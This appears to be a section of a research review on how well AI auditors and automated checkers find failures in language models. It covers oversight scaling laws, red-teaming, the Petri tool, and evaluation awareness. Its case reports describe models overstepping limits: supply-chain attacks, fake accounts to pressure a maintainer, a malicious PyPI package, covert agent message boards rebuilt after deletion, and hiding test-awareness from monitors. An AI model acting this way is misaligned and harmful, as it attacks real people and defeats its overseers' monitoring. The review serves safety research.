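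The best method also depends on what the tests are for. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compared ways of estimating the score of a data-analysis agent at Meta without running its whole benchmark. Adaptive selection was the most accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point using 200 questions. The researchers still adopted fixed subsets, balanced by difficulty, because they were simpler to operate.

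## Scaling studies: weaker checkers, stronger targets and many checkers

In many of the experiments so far, the checker was at least as capable as its target. For scalable oversight, a weaker, trusted system must check a stronger one. Several studies measure how a checker's success changes as this gap in capability grows.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game in which the target tries to get away with something and the checker tries to stop it. They varied both sides by pairing many models with each other in both roles. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings, one as checker and one as target. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

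p = 1 / (1 + 10^((T − C)/400))

Here p is the checker's chance of winning, C is the checker's rating in the game and T is the target's rating. If the ratings are equal, the checker has a 50% chance. The chance falls to 24% if the target is rated 200 points higher, and to 9.1% at 400 points higher.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill to stay flat until a model is able to play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this pattern. They then fitted lines to four games that resemble oversight:

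| Game | Checker's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one secret killer | Helps both sides, checkers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps checkers only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Helps targets much more | 10.0% |
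| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Helps checkers, hardly affects targets | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is in general ability, and the estimates allow for a chain of intermediate checkers wherever that helps. Debate's 51.7% is the highest figure but barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The figure for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the games, where even the strongest targets did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest checkers. It probably comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested. More capable models did better at this game mainly because more of their backdoors worked; their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the checker.

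The games are only loosely related to exploratory testing. The checker in Backdoor Code inspects a finished program, and the debate judge reads a finished transcript. Mafia is closer, because the villagers question each other over several rounds and can use each answer to choose the next question. In that game, detection improved faster than deception as general ability increased, which is mildly encouraging for checkers that explore.

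### Chains of checkers

Engels and colleagues also ask whether a weak model could check a slightly stronger one, which would then check an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the game favours checkers by 400 rating points when both sides have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one rating point in either role. Against a target that is 400 points more capable, the checker has no advantage, and a direct check succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them in capability, the checker is 200 points ahead at each of two steps. Each step then succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a third step lowers the chance that every step succeeds to 56%.

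If the game favours neither side, a chain succeeds less often than a direct check. The direct check succeeds 9.1% of the time. Each step of a two-step chain succeeds 24% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds only 6% of the time. A chain therefore helps only when the checker's task is easier than the target's.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model which loses to its checker becomes trustworthy enough to check the next one. Exploratory testing alone can't show that the model is trustworthy, because even a checker that reports every failure it can recognise may miss others.

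### Red-teaming across a capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, again varied both the attackers and the targets. They tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 attacking models and 29 targets. They first retrained the attackers so that they would not refuse to take part. For each of 50 harmful requests, an attacker had up to 25 attempts to get the target to comply, and it could adapt its attempts using the target's earlier replies and a judge's feedback.

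Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. If the attacker answers a share a of the questions correctly and the target a share t, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

The attacker's success rate s against a typical target then follows

ln(s/(1 − s)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The strongest attacker scored about 62% on the test. The formula predicts that it would succeed on 31% of requests against a target with the same score, and on 9% against a target that scores 80%. For an attacker that scores 80% against a target that scores 62%, the formula predicts success on 68% of requests.

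A low success rate against strong targets could mean that the targets have fewer weaknesses or that the attackers missed some of the targets' weaknesses. Comparing different attackers on the same target helps separate these explanations. Stronger attackers usually succeeded on more requests, so weaker attackers must have missed some weaknesses. This is direct evidence that less capable checkers have lower recall.

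The effect of the target's capability is less certain, because more capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training, and developers rarely disclose how much. Four early Llama models resisted even much stronger attackers, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. General capability is also an incomplete measure of how well a model attacks. In the Google DeepMind study of long conversations, training made a small model far better at getting targets to withdraw correct answers. But Panfilov and colleagues caution that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer targets.

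The paper also forecasts how well human testers will do by treating a person as an attacker who scores 89.8%. The formula predicts an 11% success rate for such a person against a target that scores 95%. This forecast may be too low, because people carry what they learn from one request to the next, whereas each attack in the experiment started afresh.

These attackers knew which behaviour they were trying to produce. Exploratory checkers have a harder job, because they have to recognise hidden failures as well as trigger them. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge that gave the attacker feedback, the success rate over all 25 attempts hardly changed, because a separate, reliable judge read every reply afterwards. When they counted only the attempt that the feedback judge had ranked highest, stronger feedback judges led to more successes. A weak checker testing a strong target may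 have no reliable judge to review its transcripts, so it could trigger a failure and then discard it.

### Studies that vary the checker

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested models on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, using an auditor to question the target and a judge to score the conversation. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gave a passing or low-severity rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 considered serious. The figure was about 10% for the two largest local judges and 4% when GPT-5 judged the cases again.

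Stronger auditors lowered the safety scores of both ordinary targets and copies whose refusals the researchers had disabled. After the researchers added GPT-5 to the tests, the choice of auditor explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of judge did, as in the CART experiment. Gautam and colleagues also varied the target, but in their main experiments they used only auditors and judges at least as capable as the target because they assumed weaker ones would be unreliable. Those experiments therefore don't test whether weaker models can reliably check stronger ones, which is the most important question for scalable oversight.

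*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) compares nine models as auditors of ten research experiments. More capable models tended to be better at distinguishing sabotaged work from honest work (a correlation of 0.59) and at diagnosing what was wrong. That correlation means general capability accounts for about a third of the variation between auditors. The estimate is rough because it is based on only nine models, some from the same families. Leaving out one model at a time gave correlations between 0.46 and 0.68.

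Two capable auditors can also disagree. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 obtained very different rates of harmful compliance from the same target, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A developer who used only one of them would not have seen that the result depended on the auditor.

An AI assistant can also help a weaker checker. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 71 people tested generative AI with and without an AI assistant. On average, 4.0% of their probes exposed a failure without the assistant and 14.2% with it, and the number of strategies each person tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. Thirty people improved, six did worse, and the other 35 found no failures with or without the assistant.

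### Independent runs and teams

A developer without a checker as strong as the target could use many weaker ones. The simplest way is to have each checker work alone on the whole charter, then merge the reports. If each run has a 9.1% chance of finding a particular fault, there is a 61% chance that at least one of ten independent runs will find it.

This overstates the benefit if the checker cannot find some faults at all. Suppose it has an 18.2% chance of finding each of half the faults and no chance of finding the rest. Its average is still 9.1%, but ten runs will find only 43% of the faults, and no number of runs will find more than half. The overlap between repeated runs on *GUITAR-Bench* suggests this second case is more realistic. Pooling also collects the false reports from every run, which somebody has to check.

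Checkers could instead work as a team and divide the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong, although its agents were building software rather than testing it. In one task, a single agent or a team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program.

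The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them, at $4,000 each, to meet the first goal. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The share of cases caught therefore depends partly on which goal the agents put first.

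Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

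The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out why. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. In their regression, the single agent is 24.1 points ahead of the team. The lead falls to 18.4 points after allowing for whether anyone tested the program, to 16.8 after also allowing for whether anyone noticed harm, and to 3.9 after allowing for attempts to fix it.

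The largest part of the explained gap came from failing to act on a problem, though the split depends on the order in which the researchers added the three behaviours. A checker's job usually ends with a report, so the smaller part, about 7 points, is more relevant to checkers. The three behaviours also explain the gap better in the sepsis task than in the recommender task, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

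Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat did not reliably help either. Making one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification by itself hardly changed how often teams tested the program, but it seems to have helped by making the agents more cautious.

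A team of checkers could fail in the same way. Suppose one checker tests the travel agent's payment service and another tests its messages to customers. The payment service returns an empty code, as documented, and the message correctly passes on the status "ok". Each checker might approve its own part, even though the customer is told about a charge that never happened. A checker responsible for the whole booking would be more likely to compare the two. Teams can also divide the work by role, as GUITester and AnyPoC do, where one agent decides whether a suspected fault is real.

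Srinivasan and colleagues compared each team with one agent, so their results do not show whether nine checkers working separately would find more than nine working together on the same budget. They also tested only Claude models.

### Shared blind spots and self-preference

A checker from the same family as its target may make the same mistakes. One reason, given in a comment on the forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, is that a model in effect judges an answer by answering the question itself and comparing the results, and two copies of one model tend to give the same answer.

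For example, suppose a target chooses a wrong answer to a question with four options. An unrelated checker that gets 20% of such questions wrong, and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, will choose the same wrong answer about 7% of the time. A copy of the target that repeats its answers 80% of the time will approve the mistake 80% of the time, even though it could have the same benchmark score as the unrelated checker.

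Choosing a checker from another company may not solve the problem for long. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Harder questions did not explain the trend. This weakens panels of AI judges, whose votes count as separate evidence only if their errors differ. The finding also fits the results on SecPRBench, where models from several companies missed many of the same flaws.

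The evidence that it matters whether two models share a family comes mostly from studies of models as judges. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of models in the same family, even after the researchers accounted for quality. Familiarity or similar stylistic preferences could explain this as well as self-preference could. The evidence is less clear for finding failures. In the CART experiment, Kimi's failure rate when it tested a copy of itself was within the range for five of the six other checkers, and only GPT's was far higher.

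A checker from any family can also misread the results of its own tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models and set their token limit too low. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, which Astra presented as a key finding about the models' abilities. The agents testing Android applications often made the opposite mistake, attributing faults in the program to their own clicks. A checker can catch either error by changing its set-up and rerunning the test, as the one testing the travel agent did when it replaced the empty code with a valid one.

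## Case reports from released models, and targets that recognise a test

Developers now run exploratory checkers on the models they release. Nobody has planted failures in these models, so most of the evidence is case reports. Some describe failures that an audit found, and others describe failures that surfaced outside an audit. Several of the latter, from the summer of 2026, involve models whose developers had already audited models of the same family.

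### How Petri works

Anthropic released Petri, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher writes seed instructions in ordinary language, each describing a situation or behaviour to investigate, much like a charter. For each seed, a checker, which Anthropic calls the auditor, makes a plan and starts a conversation with the target. The auditor can write the target's standing instructions, send it messages as a user, invent tools for it and make up their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and people read the most worrying ones.

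Rewinding lets the auditor test a new idea without rebuilding a long scenario. But it makes results harder to count, because a transcript that ends in misbehaviour may be the last of several attempts from the same point.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ran from about 0.15 to about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the results very provisional. A set of 111 scenarios leaves out many unusual situations, and Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which makes its low score hard to interpret.

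The study was more informative where the researchers followed up one odd behaviour. In some scenarios, the target was an agent in a fictional company with a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing was buried in the files, and several models tried to disclose it without being asked. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time, as the checker did with the travel agent's payment service. Models disclosed much less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. GPT-5's average score, for example, fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05.

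Some models also reported conduct that the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that they were partly following a familiar kind of story rather than weighing the harm. If a test had included only serious fraud, the same behaviour might have looked like good judgement.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025 and published their findings that August. In these tests, Anthropic used earlier versions of these agents to bring out whistleblowing and reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose). An exchange like this means a company is not the only judge of its own models, though each company still chooses what to look for in the other's.

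Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations, so that others will regard the results as neutral. Petri's third version separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify either. It also works with Bloom, a tool that examines a single chosen behaviour in depth, and with an add-on called Dish, which is meant to make scenarios more realistic. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

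### Audits and fixed tests in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and the tests it ran on that model. Anthropic's cards include both exploratory audits and fixed tests, but they were not designed to compare the two, so readers have to infer the differences from individual cases.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a business evaluation and rationalised it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Anthropic cites this as an early sign of a problem that became much more serious in the summer of 2026. A fixed test that covered only the model's opinion of price-fixing would have missed this behaviour.

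Fixed tests are better at ranking models on a known weakness. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the model had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The benchmark measured how well Mythos 5 resists such instructions, not whether it would write them to manipulate other people's agents, as it did in July 2026. In the same card, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind that of Mythos Preview, the earlier Mythos model.

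Fixed tests can also expose failures they weren't designed to find, if someone looks beyond the score. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, according to its *Updates on AISI's work* for July 2026. If an evaluation checks only the answer, a model that cheats to get the right one receives full marks.

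### A capability test that attacked real people

UK AISI's most serious case came later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes seven models working on a challenge in which an agent must find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most that the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

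In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also wrote hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. A human reviewer caught and rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

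The challenge was a test that any fixed evaluation might contain, but it triggered a failure that nobody had been looking for and for which it had no oracle. General security monitoring detected the behaviour three days after it began on 25 July, by flagging data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Agents exploring web and Android applications also lacked an oracle for many of the defects they triggered.

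Mythos 5 took such an action in 9 of 43 runs, so ten runs would include at least one about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, so ten runs would include one only about 25% of the time. An audit of Mythos 5 therefore needed the right situation more than a large number of runs. That situation combined a very hard task, open internet access and, in some runs, an error in the instructions that made the intended solution impossible. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with this error. But the error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where the task was solvable.

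UK AISI's earlier alignment tests examined whether models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted such sabotage spontaneously, but warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios. None of this work shows how the models would treat strangers who got in the way of a solution.

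### Other incidents and what earlier audits had covered

Anthropic found four incidents in its own hacking tests, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to reach a real security company's database.

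Anthropic states that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same recklessness, such as when Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials, so the audits had found the tendency but not how far it could go. Anthropic has since added this kind of exercise to its tests. This will help with repeats of the incident but, because of the pesticide paradox, less with new problems.

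OpenAI's best-known case also began in a test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI's agents involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used the company's internal package manager as a message board for weeks, sharing exploits, credentials and assignments. After OpenAI deleted the board and rebuilt the system, the agents re-created the board by another method. A Washington Post article listed in the AI Incident Database reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that models had stopped answering the questions in a hacking test. Scientific American's account mentions no earlier audit of agents that could leave each other messages, and a checker that talks to one target at a time could not have observed this behaviour.

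Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes and that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Monitoring finds a failure only after the agent has acted, so it doesn't replace testing, but it can catch failures in situations nobody imagined beforehand.

Failures have also occurred outside tests. Anthropic describes an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A maintainer rejected the change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. Anthropic treats the case as a real-world warning sign of the kind of behaviour its researchers look for in simulations with models from six developers.

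### Counting what the audits missed

Case reports can't show what share of a model's failures an audit found, and they over-represent failures that leave traces, such as strange network traffic or an angry maintainer. They also rarely state how many tests, tokens or hours of reading an audit used, so even a striking discovery doesn't show that exploration found more than a fixed evaluation would have with the same resources.

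Anthropic's search of its own records comes closer to a count than most case reports do. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

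Finding four known incidents out of four is weak evidence of high recall. A search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, if each detection were independent. The search's designers also knew what the incidents looked like. When Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the PyPI attack because they judged from Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A similar search that relied on the reasoning could miss the most important cases. UK AISI has also searched old records, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

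### Exploring after the incident

Once UK AISI knew what to look for, it could use an exploratory tool to search for it widely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used Petri, with Opus 5 as the auditor, on 100 scenarios, each a simulated hacking challenge with a stated target. The model being tested began with a summary of its own earlier failed attempts, as an agent does on a long task when its record no longer fits into its working memory. The summary let the researchers start near the point where an agent runs out of permitted ideas. This was useful because the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, far longer than a typical test conversation.

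The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
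| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it could not work out how to carry out the attack, and a more capable model might find a way. In a fixed evaluation that recorded only whether an attack occurred, the two models would look equally safe.

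The rates also depend heavily on who writes the scenarios. In Anthropic's simulated copy of a misconfigured challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In UK AISI's scenarios, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two teams used different set-ups and counted different actions, so their figures don't conflict. Both teams chose situations to provoke the behaviour, so neither set of figures measures how often it happens in use.

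Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident. They took the record of Mythos 5's work just before it submitted the malicious code, had it summarised in the usual way, and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with invented tool results or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet even after 16 additions, it attacked in every run when allowed to continue. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

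Direct questions would therefore have given a falsely reassuring picture of Mythos 5. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear for just three of them, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

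The replay also helped explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on, which they call motivated reasoning. They can't say which part of the training produced it because they knew little about how Anthropic trained the model.

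### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a target's recognition that it is being tested. It limits both fixed and exploratory tests, because they show only how the target behaves while it is being tested. UK AISI considers it significantly harder to test whether a model will misbehave than to test what it can do, and evaluation awareness is a large part of the difficulty.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that can bias a test in opposite directions. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in use, so the test underestimates the risk. The test may overestimate the risk if the model thinks its surroundings are simulated and does things it would not do to real people.

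In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but the gap suggests that written reasoning omits some of what a model can work out. Newer Anthropic models mentioned the possibility far more often and attacked far less.

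Two explanations fit that pattern. UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic instead suggests better training as a possible cause. There is some evidence for this, as Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept out of that training. But a model could recognise that evaluation as a test too. Both causes may contribute, and these results don't show how much each does.

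In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. At least 21% of runs, or about two thirds of those with an attack, must therefore have included both. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, but Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were outside its assigned task, whether or not they were simulated.

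Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Sonnet 4.5 was already far better than earlier models at knowing when it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that this model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 in the automated audit. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and to changes in how the model worded them. Anthropic's interpretability tools suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. People who read only the transcripts would miss some of these cases.

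A model's answers can also depend on who it thinks will read them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI attack, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its response.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The most direct remedy is to copy the conditions of real use. Dish runs Petri's scenarios with the target's real system prompt and the harness it would have in a released product. Souly and colleagues built a harness that imitates a real coding tool. Their auditor often rewound the conversation when the target refused or showed signs of recognising the test. Rewinding keeps a scenario going, but it removes evidence of awareness from the final transcript and favours versions where the target didn't object. A careful study would also report the discarded branches.

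Other tests start from records of real work, as UK AISI's replay of the incident did. Anthropic used a similar method on the PyPI attack, restarting Mythos 5 at chosen points in the original record and editing the evidence it saw. Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. The same method, applied to another incident, showed that Opus 4.7 attacked much less when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These replays begin realistically, but they can only cover situations that have already occurred, and their later tool results are still invented. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

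It is unclear whether long, improvised scenarios are easier to recognise as tests than fixed ones. Järviniemi and colleagues did not run fixed versions of their scenarios, so their awareness figures don't allow a comparison. An auditor that invents tool results for hours has many chances to contradict itself, and capable targets check the results they are given. Opus 5, for example, considered whether the security certificates it received would pass a real cryptographic test, which an invented certificate would fail. A fixed evaluation can avoid such slips by using real programs and files, but its wording may be familiar from training data, and an isolated question with one right answer looks like an exam. A direct comparison would give the same models the same task twice, once with real tool results and once with improvised ones, and then ask them whether it was a test.

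A real environment can still contain clues that an agent is being tested. UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and reports that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Making tests perfectly realistic would still leave a problem, because models also mistake reality for a test. In July, Mythos 5 called the maintainer a simulated persona while it was on the real internet, and it acted on that false claim. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models express the same belief in ordinary use, so they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has stated that nothing is real.
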